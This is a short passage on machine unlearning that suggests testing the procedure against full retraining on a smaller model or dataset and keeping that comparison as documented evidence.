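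A developer could also test the unlearning procedure where retraining is feasible, on a smaller model or a smaller collection with a similar amount of overlap between owners. They could compare the unlearned model with a retrained one and use the comparison to choose the settings. The result might not carry over to the full model. But since unlearning is a property of the procedure and not of the final weights, a documented comparison with real retraining is relevant evidence, and the developer can repeat it whenever the data or the method changes.
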